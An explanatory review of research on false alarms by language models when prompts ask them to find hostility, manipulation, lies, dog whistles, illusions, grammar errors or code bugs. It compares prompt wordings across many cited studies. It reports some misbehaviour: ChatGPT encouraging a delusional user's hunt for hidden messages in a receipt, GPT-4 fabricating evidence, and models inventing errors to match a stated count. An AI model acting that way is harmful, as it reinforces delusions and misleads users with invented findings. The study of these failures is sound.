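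The same sentence affected other models differently. Melis and colleagues scored each prompt with macro-F1, which combines both kinds of error and is 100 when every answer is correct. Adding the sentence to an otherwise identical definition raised Mistral's score on all three test collections, for example from 76.9 to 80.7 on a set of purpose-written posts. It lowered the score of Meta's Llama-3-8B on all three, from 79.7 to 77.4 on that set, and hardly changed that of Google's Flan-T5. Llama-3 already tended to flag harmless posts, and adding a definition of hate speech generally made this worse. It did especially badly on posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, misclassifying 94% of them. One such post was "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!"

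A much larger effect appeared in a task unrelated to hostility. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to say whether a question contained a hint about its answer. In 220 trials with no hint, models told to check for hints reported one 68% of the time. An instruction to look for something can therefore accompany a very high rate of false alarms, but hints in a quiz question are very different from hostility in a message.

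### False alarms without a warning

Models also label harmless posts as hateful when the prompt only asks whether they are hateful. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) documented this in an earlier generation of models, Llama-2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study used three collections of implicit hate speech and harmless statements, and asked about each statement in five ways. The model had to answer yes or no, choose between two options, fill a gap with "hateful" or "neutral", explain its answer, or answer and name the target of the hate.

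Zhang and colleagues compared each model's precision with its recall, or hit rate. Recall is higher than precision whenever false alarms outnumber misses. On two of the collections, Llama-2 and Mixtral mostly had higher recall than precision, and on one of those collections Mixtral's gap ranged from 20 to 50 points. GPT-3.5's errors were nearly balanced, with slightly more misses than false alarms.

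Llama-2 and Mixtral did not show the same general tendency on the third collection, where the harmless statements are more straightforward and may not mention vulnerable groups. Zhang and colleagues concluded that mentioning such a group, or a topic connected with discrimination, can be enough to make a model classify a harmless statement as hateful. This is plausible, but the collections also differ in other ways.

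Asking for the target of the hate presupposes that there is one, so it might produce more false alarms than a plain question. For Llama-2 on Latent Hatred, a collection of tweets, the gap was 24 points with the request for a target and 17 with the plain question. But for Mixtral on another collection, the plain question was among the worst wordings. None of the five wordings was clearly best. All of them asked about hate, so the experiment has no neutral request to compare them with.

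Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, investigated what triggers these false alarms. They gave GPT-4o comments that people had judged harmless, and about half of the ones it flagged contained no offensive words. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the comment "Yes you are." toxic when it appeared alone. They also prompted models to describe who might have written the comments and in what situation. These descriptions involved politics, arguments and conspiracy theories more often for comments the model had wrongly flagged than for those it had correctly passed.

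They then tested whether the topic influenced the judgement. They placed a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, either saying it came from a discussion about politics or using neutral wording of the same form. Mentioning politics raised the false alarm rate by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points across three models, and mentioning Republicans raised it by 0.2 to 1.2. These effects are small, but a suggestive topic is a much weaker cue than an instruction to find hostility, so they are weak evidence of how much such an instruction would matter.

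Wang and colleagues also asked models to justify their false alarms, with a prompt that began "Explain why the following comment is toxic". The answers were vague and formulaic. One of OpenAI's GPT models attributed "I hope you have no children in school" to someone who probably wanted to insult another person's parenting or intelligence. Because the prompt presupposed that the comment was toxic, the answer cannot show why the model had flagged it, but it does show that a model will supply a hostile motive when told a comment is toxic.

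Newer models still raise many false alarms. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 online news comments that several people had rated for toxicity, and asked the models the same question as the raters. On a sample of about 60,000 comments, Haiku called 19% of the harmless ones toxic and Sonnet 23%. Across the full collection of 1.25 million, Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments without "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. The corresponding rates for a single human rater, judged against the others, were 6% and 10%.

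Yue changed the pronouns to test whether they caused the false alarms. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among clearly harmless comments deep in a discussion, replacing "you" with "they" reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 28% to 20%. Replacing "they" with "you" in other harmless comments increased the share from 10% to 15%. All seven language models Yue tested flagged comments with many second-person words too often.

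Most office emails address the reader as "you", so a model with this bias could easily misread them. Yue found the same bias on Reddit and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots.

### When background information misleads

More background often helps someone judge an ambiguous message, but it can also bring in hostility from outside the message. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write background for each post in the Latent Hatred dataset, including any implicit meanings. They then gave both the post and the background to a much smaller classifier they had trained to recognise hate speech.

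The background improved the classifier's overall score, but it also led the classifier to flag 187 harmless posts (4.4% of the test set) that it had judged correctly without the background. One warned people that becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right online movement, would ruin their lives. When given background on what groypers believe, the classifier labelled the warning as hateful. It also missed 158 hateful posts that it had previously caught, often because a long neutral explanation outweighed a short hateful remark.

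Gemini did not make these final judgements, so the result does not show that a language model would make the same mistake. But a model that first lists everything a phrase might imply and then decides whether the phrase is hostile could go wrong in a similar way.

### Manipulation in film dialogue

Manipulation resembles concealed hostility more closely than hate speech does, because a manipulator often tries to sound well-meaning. In the first large test, *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts and had three people judge whether each contained manipulation. They then questioned models about 899 dialogues that all three people had judged free of it. Llama-2-7B labelled 895 of these manipulative, Llama-2-13B labelled 879, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled 312, or 35%. GPT-4 Turbo often mistook swearing and general rudeness for manipulation.

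On a test set that also included manipulative dialogues, Llama-2-13B had a recall of .997 and a precision of .693. About 69% of the dialogues were manipulative, so a program that always answered yes would have had about the same precision. GPT-4 Turbo had a recall of .682 and a precision of .788.

GPT-4 Turbo's precision was much lower where manipulation was rarer, as expected from Lyon's calculations for child interviews. While building the collection, the researchers used the model to search a large archive of film dialogue. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged 914 to be false alarms, which gives a precision of 34%.

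The 35% false alarm rate is probably higher than GPT-4 Turbo's rate would be on everyday conversation. The researchers picked dialogues that contained phrases typical of manipulators or that a trained classifier had flagged, so even the harmless ones tended to look suspicious.

Later studies tried to improve the results with better prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques*, found that GPT-4o caught 95% of the manipulative dialogues when asked a plain question, with a precision of .741. If their test set had the usual mix of dialogues, GPT-4o must have flagged about three quarters of the harmless ones, roughly twice GPT-4 Turbo's rate. Asking it to reason step by step raised that share to nearly 80% but did not help it catch more manipulative dialogues. Yang and colleagues read some of the reasoning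 and found that GPT-4o treated neutral or vague replies as signs of manipulation and gave too much weight to informal or broken speech.

In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise what each speaker was trying to achieve before it judged whether the dialogue was manipulative. Looking for hidden hostility requires similar attention to motive. The table converts their error counts into rates, using a sample of about 605 manipulative and 271 harmless dialogues.

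| Prompt | Manipulative dialogues missed | Harmless dialogues flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 31% | 35% |
| Plain question with three examples | 30% | 35% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 26% | 37% |
| Summary of intentions first | 21% | 41% |

Thinking about intentions helped GPT-4 find more manipulation but also led to more false alarms. Ma and colleagues considered this trade-off worthwhile because they wanted to help people who were being manipulated. They also argued that the model's main weakness was missing manipulation, since it had 187 misses and only 96 false alarms with the plain question. But the sample contained more than twice as many manipulative dialogues as harmless ones, and the table shows that GPT-4 was slightly more likely to get a harmless dialogue wrong than a manipulative one.

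Models can also notice wrongdoing but mislabel it. *PRISON* (2025), a study of criminal behaviour in fictional scenarios, used GPT-4o to label what the characters said. GPT-4o often labelled plain orders as psychological manipulation, including an instruction to come out from behind some drapes when the phone rang. The speaker was giving orders for a crime, but the definition of manipulation required exploiting someone's emotional weakness, which the speaker did not do.

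Nobody appears to have published comparable false alarm rates for the leading models of 2026 on manipulative dialogue. Yue's results make it unlikely that the problem has disappeared, although they concern toxicity rather than manipulation. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models may not be steadily improving.

### A charitable view of a whistleblower

Models can also be less suspicious than people. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about a doctor, Bauer, who learns that a colleague is charging an insurer for treatment that never took place. Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Models rated twelve statements about Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and Wu and Shi compared their ratings with those of 867 people from earlier studies.

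When Bauer reported the fraud, Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models all agreed less than people did that Bauer wanted to harm or humiliate others, and agreed more than people did that Bauer wanted to help. Every statement about malice named a bad motive directly, but that alone was not enough to make the models accept it.

A model that gives a low rating for malice may not have inferred any, or it may have inferred some and learned in post-training not to report it. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these possibilities by examining Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, differing only in a sentence that gave the person's motive. They then used these texts to train a linear probe for each motive, which is a weighted sum of the activations that is high when a text states that motive.

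They applied the probes just before Gemma gave its rating. They put the probe's reading and the rating on a common scale, where 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state an opposite one. A rating below the probe's reading would suggest that Gemma represented the motive more strongly than its rating showed. These are the results when Bauer reported the fraud within the clinic.

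| Motive | Probe's reading | Gemma's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

For the two bad motives, the differences between Gemma's ratings and the probe's readings were small enough to be chance, so there was no sign that Gemma's internal judgement was harsher than its ratings. For the two good motives, the ratings were well above the probe's readings. Wu and Shi checked that the probe could detect malice by adding a sentence saying that Bauer wanted to harm the colleague, and the reading rose to about 1. A linear probe can still miss information that the model stores in another form. Wu and Shi could probe only Gemma because the Claude models' internal activations are not public.

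A model with this charitable default could still respond strongly to a warning. In a second story, an employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have misled customers, and Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". At most 1% of its answers mentioned harming, embarrassing or getting back at the colleagues, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55% and 93%, depending on what Stephan did. When they added an irrelevant sentence about Stephan moving an armchair, the share stayed at 7% or less.

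Gemma rarely suggested malice unless the prompt supplied a reason, and then it did so readily. An instruction such as "Identify the concealed hostility" might have the same effect. Stephan's grudge is a fact that makes malice more likely, so Gemma was right to take it into account, but a user's instruction may reflect only a guess. A model that treated the guess as a fact about the writer would raise false alarms, though Wu and Shi did not test this.

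Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 were tested in both studies. They judged Bauer more generously than people did in the whistleblower study, but they judged news comments more harshly than people did, so the whistleblower results don't show that these models are charitable in general. The contrast could arise because Bauer had done something most people admire, or because the comments came with a question about toxicity.

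Further evidence suggests that models do not simply agree with whatever a question puts to them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral questions, in which the model chose between two labelled answers, with questions that invited it to say yes or agree. People tend to give more positive answers to the second kind, but the models usually gave fewer. If a warning does produce false alarms, a general tendency to say yes is probably not the whole reason.

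### Disputed labels and the missing comparison

Some of the false alarms in these studies may be reasonable readings. For example, Haiku flagged the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child," which no human rater called toxic but many people would consider an insult. Haiku's reaction to "you" in friendly comments is still a fault, but its actual false alarm rate may be lower than Yue's figures indicate.

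Zhou's labels are even less certain. When three outside readers labelled a sample of the ironic statements, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.30). On that sample, the models' error rate was 28% by the research team's labels and 52% by the outside readers' majority labels. Telling the models to consider irony brought their answers closer to the team's labels, but other readers might not think the new answers were better.

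The other collections have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues used Latent Hatred, in which Brook and Markov found posts that seemed mislabelled or open to several valid readings. For the film dialogues, agreement between annotators on whether there was any manipulation had a kappa of 0.60. *CogManip* (2026), a later test of manipulative behaviour, concedes that judging covert manipulation "inherently involves subjective interpretation".

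Better labels would make the false alarm rates more accurate, but they wouldn't show how much the instruction contributed to them. Nearly every prompt in these studies mentioned hate, toxicity or manipulation, and the one in *CLAIM* (2025), a study of courtroom dialogue, also called the model "a manipulation detection expert". GPT-4 Turbo flagged 35% of the harmless film dialogues when asked about manipulation. If the researchers had only asked it to summarise them, it might have mentioned manipulation in almost none of them, or in just as many.

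## Do models find lies and coded messages because they were asked to?

Research on lies comes closer to the comparison that research on hostility lacked. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) gave people and early chatbots true and false statements. GPT-4 did not suspect deception when the prompt did not ask whether the statements were honest. When the prompts did ask, the models still judged 67% to 99% of the statements to be true, compared with 59% to 64% for people.

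In psychology, a truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are, and a lie bias is the opposite. If "yes" means "this is a lie", a truth-biased judge has a high criterion for saying yes and a lie-biased judge has a low one. A false alarm is an honest statement that the judge calls a lie.

### Telling a model that a text might be deceptive

The wording of the prompt affected even those early models. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) lists the earlier results by prompt. The models caught 1% of the lies when a neutral prompt asked for a verdict, and 5% when the prompt raised the possibility of deception more directly. When the prompt stated how common lies were, they caught 45%, but their false alarm rate rose from almost zero to 22%.

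Barkett and colleagues then tested eight newer models on 100 truthful and 100 deceptive hotel reviews. In one prompt, they asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. In another, they began with "The following text might be deceptive or truthful" and asked which it was. In the last, they told the model, correctly, that half of the texts were deceptive. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of deceptive reviews the model caught, and the second is the percentage of truthful reviews it called deceptive.

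| Model | "Lying or telling the truth?" | "Might be deceptive or truthful" | "Half are deceptive" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 / 14 | 80 / 61 | 74 / 48 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33 / 8 | 43 / 26 | 50 / 39 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 / 5 | 42 / 20 | 32 / 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44 / 36 | 47 / 46 | 50 / 45 |
| OpenAI o3 | 59 / 25 | 75 / 26 | 60 / 26 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7 / 4 | 8 / 2 | 32 / 15 |
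| GPT-4.1 | 10 / 1 | 12 / 2 | 27 / 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 / 42 | 50 / 47 | 79 / 78 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest change. Its false alarm rate rose from 14% to 61% when the prompt included a sentence that mentioned deception and truth evenly and did not say that any review was fake. The rate was lower when the prompt said that half of the reviews were fake, even though that is a stronger claim. GPT-4.1's results barely changed with the "might be" prompt. o3 caught more fakes with it and raised almost no extra false alarms. There were only 100 reviews of each kind, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

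This experiment kept the reviews the same and changed the prompt, which most of the studies of hostility did not do. It has no neutral prompt for comparison, because all three prompts were requests for a verdict on honesty. The prompts also differ in more than one way, since the first uses "lying" and the others use "deceptive", a word Claude may apply more freely to a hotel review.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why some models rarely called a review deceptive, but the prompts contained no belief for the models to agree with.

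### The same question about cheating and about friends

A model's bias can also reverse when the question stays the same. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. The model had to decide whether each speaker was lying and give a reason, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an account from Markowitz's university.

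Gemini did best on statements about people's feelings towards friends, judging 71.7% of them to be true and getting 57.7% right. When people answered questions about whether they had cheated, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying.

Higley reports that in one study Gemini correctly judged 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. Cohen writes in *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, a news report on the research, that these figures come from a short interrogation setting. Gemini judged about 86% of the liars and 80% of the honest speakers to be lying, so it could hardly tell them apart.

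An interrogation may affect a model much as a detection-oriented instruction does, because the interviewer's questions already suggest that the speaker might have cheated. But the recordings about friends and about cheating differ in other ways too, so the studies don't establish that the questions have this effect.

The researchers also gave Gemini personas, such as an FBI analyst or a first-year college student. Cohen reports that these made the model more trusting or more suspicious but not meaningfully more accurate. This resembles the finding that police experience made people more willing to accuse without improving their judgement. Prompts that call a model an expert in detecting something may have the same weakness.

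Changing the share of liars affected accuracy much more. Gemini was right about 43% of the time in longer interviews, which people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the researchers made lies rare, as they are in everyday life. This could happen even if Gemini judged each speaker the same way as before. When nearly everyone is honest, accuracy depends mostly on judging the honest speakers correctly, and Gemini must have called most of them liars.

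### Thinking step by step

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* shows that a model asked only about deception can still label too many deceptive texts as honest. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected short arguments in German and English on questions such as whether camels store water in their humps. They counted an argument as deceptive if its writer did not believe it, even if it was factually correct. They also used several older collections of honest and deceptive texts.

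Their simple prompt called the model an expert at detecting deceptive intention and told it to "Evaluate whether the author of the provided text is being deceptive". All four models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, tended to call the new arguments truthful. If asking a model to look for a hidden fault were enough to make it find one, this prompt should have biased the models toward calling the arguments deceptive.

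Velutharambath and colleagues then tested more detailed prompts on GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These prompts told the model to consider signs such as internal contradictions, strategic framing and implausibility. Each prompt had two versions, and the one that also told the model to reason through the text before answering made the models, especially Mistral, more likely to answer "deceptive". One high score on the new arguments came largely from a model calling every one of them deceptive.

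The extra reasoning did not reliably improve the models. On the new arguments, apart from that one result, the best overall scores were between 0.53 and 0.57, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. The larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, mostly kept their truth bias even when they reasoned step by step.

A model given a list of suspicious signs may be more likely to find one if it writes out its search. This could explain why step-by-step reasoning increased GPT-4o's false alarms about manipulation in the film dialogues. The pattern does not hold for every model. Barkett and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering called fewer reviews truthful on average, but DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, called more reviews truthful than its ordinary model, V3, with all three prompts.

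Velutharambath and colleagues also examined Mistral's explanations for its wrong verdicts under the simple prompt. When it labeled an honest writer deceptive, its most common explanation was that the text misrepresented facts or science, even though the prompt included instructions that people can hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than accuracy. In one collection, many explanations for false alarms cited contradictions or inconsistencies. These explanations may not reveal what caused the verdicts.

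Text alone may give a judge little evidence of whether a statement is a lie. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 lie-detection models from 25 years of research. Average accuracy was 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and large language models did no better than older statistical methods. This average is uncertain because only about 12% of the reports reviewed used statements that could be checked against a known truth.

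When the evidence is this weak, small changes in a prompt can have a large effect on the verdict. Asking about lies affects models differently, and whether a model is too trusting or too suspicious also depends on the wording, the subject and whether the model reasons before answering.

### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is an expression that sounds ordinary to most people but has a second, often hateful, meaning for a particular group. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) give the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to many people but "Jewish" to some antisemites. They compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and used it to test OpenAI's GPT-3.

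In one test, GPT-3 completed a sentence about what a term means. Some prompts included the word "secretly", and some included a definition of a dog whistle. The table shows the share of answers that contained the coded meaning.

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| Definition included | 43.7% | 54.3% |

A single word that pointed to a hidden meaning therefore helped GPT-3 find real ones, mainly for terms from mainstream politics. It made little difference for internet slang, which GPT-3 knew less well. But every term in the test was a dog whistle, so the test could not show whether GPT-3 would also invent a secret meaning for an ordinary word like "bookshelf". "Bankers", for instance, usually just refers to people who work in banks, and Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most terms in their glossary have innocent meanings that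 may be more common than the coded ones.

They also asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles. On average, about two thirds of the terms it produced most often were correct. The share ranged from 91% for general requests to 50% for requests about transphobic terms. Some of the errors were openly hateful claims rather than coded ones. The true precision may be higher, because GPT-3 also named some plausible dog whistles that the glossary did not include.

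Finally, they gave GPT-4 five real messages with the instruction "Identify the dogwhistle in the following message". All five contained one, so this test had no clean texts either. One message was "Did you see Kyle? He's about this tall", in which "see Kyle" sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 correctly connected the message with white supremacy but missed the pun. It instead explained the message through a "K" hand sign whose fingers supposedly form the letters W and P, for "white power".

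GPT-4 correctly detected the dog whistle here but fabricated its evidence. The instruction presupposed a dog whistle, which may have encouraged GPT-4 to supply an explanation when it did not know the real one. But nobody asked it about the same message neutrally, so the example cannot show that the wording caused the mistake.

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) ran a test that can reveal false alarms, using 50 texts with dog whistles and 50 without. Half of the texts without dog whistles used a dog-whistle term innocently, and the other half contained no such term. In the prompt, they described the task as dog whistle detection, asked whether the sentence contained one, and told the model to identify it if so.

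Kruk and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and the hit rate. The test had 50 texts of each kind, so these two figures are enough to calculate how many texts each model flagged when the prompt gave no worked examples.

| Model | Coded texts flagged, out of 50 | Clean texts flagged, out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 49 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 10 |
| Gemini | 38 | 7 |
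| Mixtral | 26 | 8 |

GPT-3.5 caught all but one of the dog whistles but also flagged 38% of the clean texts. When the prompt included worked examples, its false alarms fell to 12 and its hits to 38. The models had some skill, since untrained people recruited online were right 67% of the time, slightly less often than the weakest model and much less often than GPT-4, which was right 85% of the time.

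The models were worse at identifying a dog whistle than at detecting that a text contained one. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 60% when it also had to name the dog whistle, and to 55% when it had to define it. Kruk and colleagues found many cases in which a model correctly labeled a text as containing a dog whistle but picked out a provocative phrase that was not coded.

The prompt always asked about dog whistles, so the false alarm rates cannot show how many errors the question caused. The test is also small, and the models are now old.

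### Illusions in ordinary pictures

A test with pictures isolates the effect of the wording much better. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested models that accept both images and text. For each of ten well-known visual illusions, Ullman made a similar picture in which nothing was misleading. For example, the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit became an ordinary duck. For an illusion in which two lines of equal length look unequal, he drew lines that were unequal. He also made simpler control pictures for nearly all of the illusions.

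Ullman first asked plain questions that did not mention illusions, such as "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" The three leading models he tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, still mistook most of the ordinary look-alikes for illusions. They might say that two clearly unequal lines only seemed unequal.

He then put "In the following visual illusion" before the same questions. The three models now reported illusions in all or nearly all of the look-alikes and did much worse on the simple controls. Five other models changed little, but they had performed poorly from the start.

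The pictures and questions stayed the same, so the added phrase probably caused the extra false alarms. The phrase presupposes an illusion, just as "Identify the concealed hostility" presupposes hostility. The people in Loftus's experiments had to rely on memory, but the false presupposition misled the models even though they received the picture along with the question.

Still, the models gave false alarms on most of the look-alikes even without the phrase. Ullman thinks they were probably matching each picture to similar ones from their training instead of examining it. An ordinary email has no famous counterpart that a model could mistake it for, so a presupposition may have less effect on text. Ullman tested only ten illusions, on models available in 2024, which are several generations behind current ones.

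### A restaurant receipt

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut. The *Wall Street Journal* reviewed the many hours of video he had posted of his conversations with ChatGPT. It reported that he had uploaded a Chinese restaurant receipt and asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages. ChatGPT's output encouraged the search and listed supposed references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

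The newspaper's account of the exchange is based on Soelberg's own recordings. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the killing by reinforcing Soelberg's delusions and turning them against his mother, and that OpenAI's design of the product made this possible.

The receipt is weak evidence about the effect of wording. Soelberg already believed that people were plotting against him. He had been talking to ChatGPT about this for months, and had turned on a memory feature that carried information between conversations. ChatGPT's answer could have come from that history as much as from the request to look for hidden messages.

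## What do models report when the errors they are told to find do not exist?

Tests of finding errors give clearer evidence than tests of finding hostility, because the tester knows the right answer in advance and can count any errors the model invents. The tester can run a program to check its output, or have a language teacher mark the mistakes in a paragraph before the model reads it. Like an instruction to find hostility, "find the errors" presupposes that there is something to find.

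The evidence is still indirect, because a model might be good at proofreading and bad at judging whether a text has a hidden meaning. A proofreader applies rules to the words on the page and doesn't have to guess at the writer's motives.

### Telling a model how many errors there are

Yang's proofreading test, ErrorBench, consists of 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. An annotator had marked three to seven errors in each. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received each passage with five different prompts, and each time had to list the errors and then give the total.

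One prompt asked whether the text had any grammatical errors. Another stated that the text contained errors and asked for all of them. The other three stated an exact number of errors, which was either the correct number, two more or two fewer. The table shows how far the models' average totals were from the annotator's.

| Model | "Any errors?" | "Contains errors" | True number | Two too high | Two too low |
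| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

Telling the models only that errors existed made little difference. Just two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed an increase too consistent to be chance, each reporting about 0.6 more errors per passage. GPT-4o's average rose by 0.9, but its answers varied so much that this could be chance.

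This tests presupposition directly, and the effect was small. But every passage contained errors, so the presupposition was always true. Telling a model that there are mistakes adds almost no information if it has already detected three. Yang did not try the two prompts on passages without errors, where the presupposition would have been false and might have had a larger effect.

Stating a number had a much larger effect on the four GPT and Claude models. Their totals changed by 3.28 to 3.74 between the lowest and highest stated numbers, which differed by four. The totals from the two Gemini models changed by only 0.14 and 0.21. When the stated number was too high, the GPT and Claude models repeated it exactly in 93% to 100% of their answers, and the Gemini models never did.

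The inflated number did not always make a model report more errors. It worked as a limit for GPT-5.4, which listed about seven errors too many when asked the neutral question but only two too many when the prompt overstated the number by two.

A total can be right even if the listed errors are wrong, so Yang also checked which errors the models had found. On 83 of the passages, the models wrote out a corrected text, and software compared their changes with those of two annotators. Yang scored the totals and the corrections separately, each from 0 to 1. Stating the true number of errors raised the average score by 0.22 for totals but only 0.04 for corrections, so the models had mostly learned what total to give.

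A rougher comparison, based on the models' descriptions of the errors in all 123 passages, suggests that many of the extra errors were unsupported. Five of the six models scored lower when the prompt overstated the number of errors by two than when it gave the true number, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same. All six scored highest when the prompt understated the number. The score gives more weight to avoiding wrong corrections than to finding every error, so the models probably dropped some of their weaker corrections first when the number was too low.

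### Five errors to fill a quota

The passage in which GPT-4o listed five unsupported errors was about how other people's apparent happiness can lead to depression. The annotator had marked four errors, including "theirselves" for "themselves" and "no problem" for "no problems". GPT-4o corrected "theirselves" and missed the other three, both when asked neutrally and when told there were six errors. Its five additions were the four complaints about spaces and one about the word "a" before "depression", although the passage has no "a" there.

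GPT-4o may have received a text that contained the spaces Yang calls nonexistent. The collection's annotation files put a space before punctuation marks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged similar spaces in another passage when asked the neutral question. If the models received the passages in that form, the spaces GPT-4o reported were real, and it invented only the "a". Even so, it mentioned the spaces only when it had six places to fill.

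Stating too low an error count in the prompt can make a model leave out real errors. Haiku listed 11 problems in a passage where the annotator had marked four. When told there were two, it listed two. One of the problems it dropped was the misspelling "intesively".

ErrorBench has no error-free texts, so it cannot show how often a model would invent errors in one. GPT-5.4's surplus of 7.3 on the neutral question suggests that the rate could be high and that the instruction would not be the only cause. Some of that surplus may be reasonable, since a second reader might mark things the first let pass. The Gemini models reported too few errors with every prompt, so ignoring the stated number does not prove that they are hard to mislead.

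Yang also points out that the experiment cannot explain why the totals changed. A model might adjust its own estimate towards the number, copy the number, or treat "exactly six errors" as an order to list six.

### Correct code that models reject

In code review, a tester can give a model a program that is already correct. Jin and Chen (2026) did this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* with more than 700 programming tasks from three public collections. Each task had a description in plain English, a correct Python program and a version with a bug. The models had to judge whether a program met its description, without running it.

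The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A longer one also asked for a brief explanation. The longest set out three steps: give a verdict, explain what is wrong if the verdict is no, and then fix the code. No prompt said that the program contained a bug, but the last two steps of the longest one applied only if it did.

The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected. These are false alarms, although Jin and Chen call them false negatives because they treat correct code as the positive case. The first number in each cell is for the HumanEval collection and the second is for MBPP.

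| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 35.9 | 58.5 / 74.1 | 73.2 / 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 34.7 | 23.2 / 35.1 | 34.1 / 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 58.5 | 34.1 / 55.7 | 36.0 / 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 / 74.7 | 86.6 / 91.9 | 84.1 / 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 60.9 | 31.1 / 47.8 | 48.8 / 74.3 |

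GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, it wrongly rejected 43 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 120 with the longest, an increase of 77. But with the longest prompt it also rejected the 4 buggy programs it had accepted with the shortest.

Every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, and the same was true on the third collection, QuixBugs. Asking for an explanation without a fix greatly increased false alarms from GPT-4o and Llama but reduced them from Mistral.

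Some of these differences are not reliable. Jin and Chen measured the rates with the longest prompt again before testing a remedy that involves running the code. GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval hardly changed (70.7%), but Claude's rose ten points to 46.0%. Gemini's was 25.0%, about the same as with the shortest prompt, and its rates on the other two collections were lower than with that prompt. The longest prompt clearly made GPT-4o and Llama reject more correct code, but the evidence that it affected Gemini is weak.

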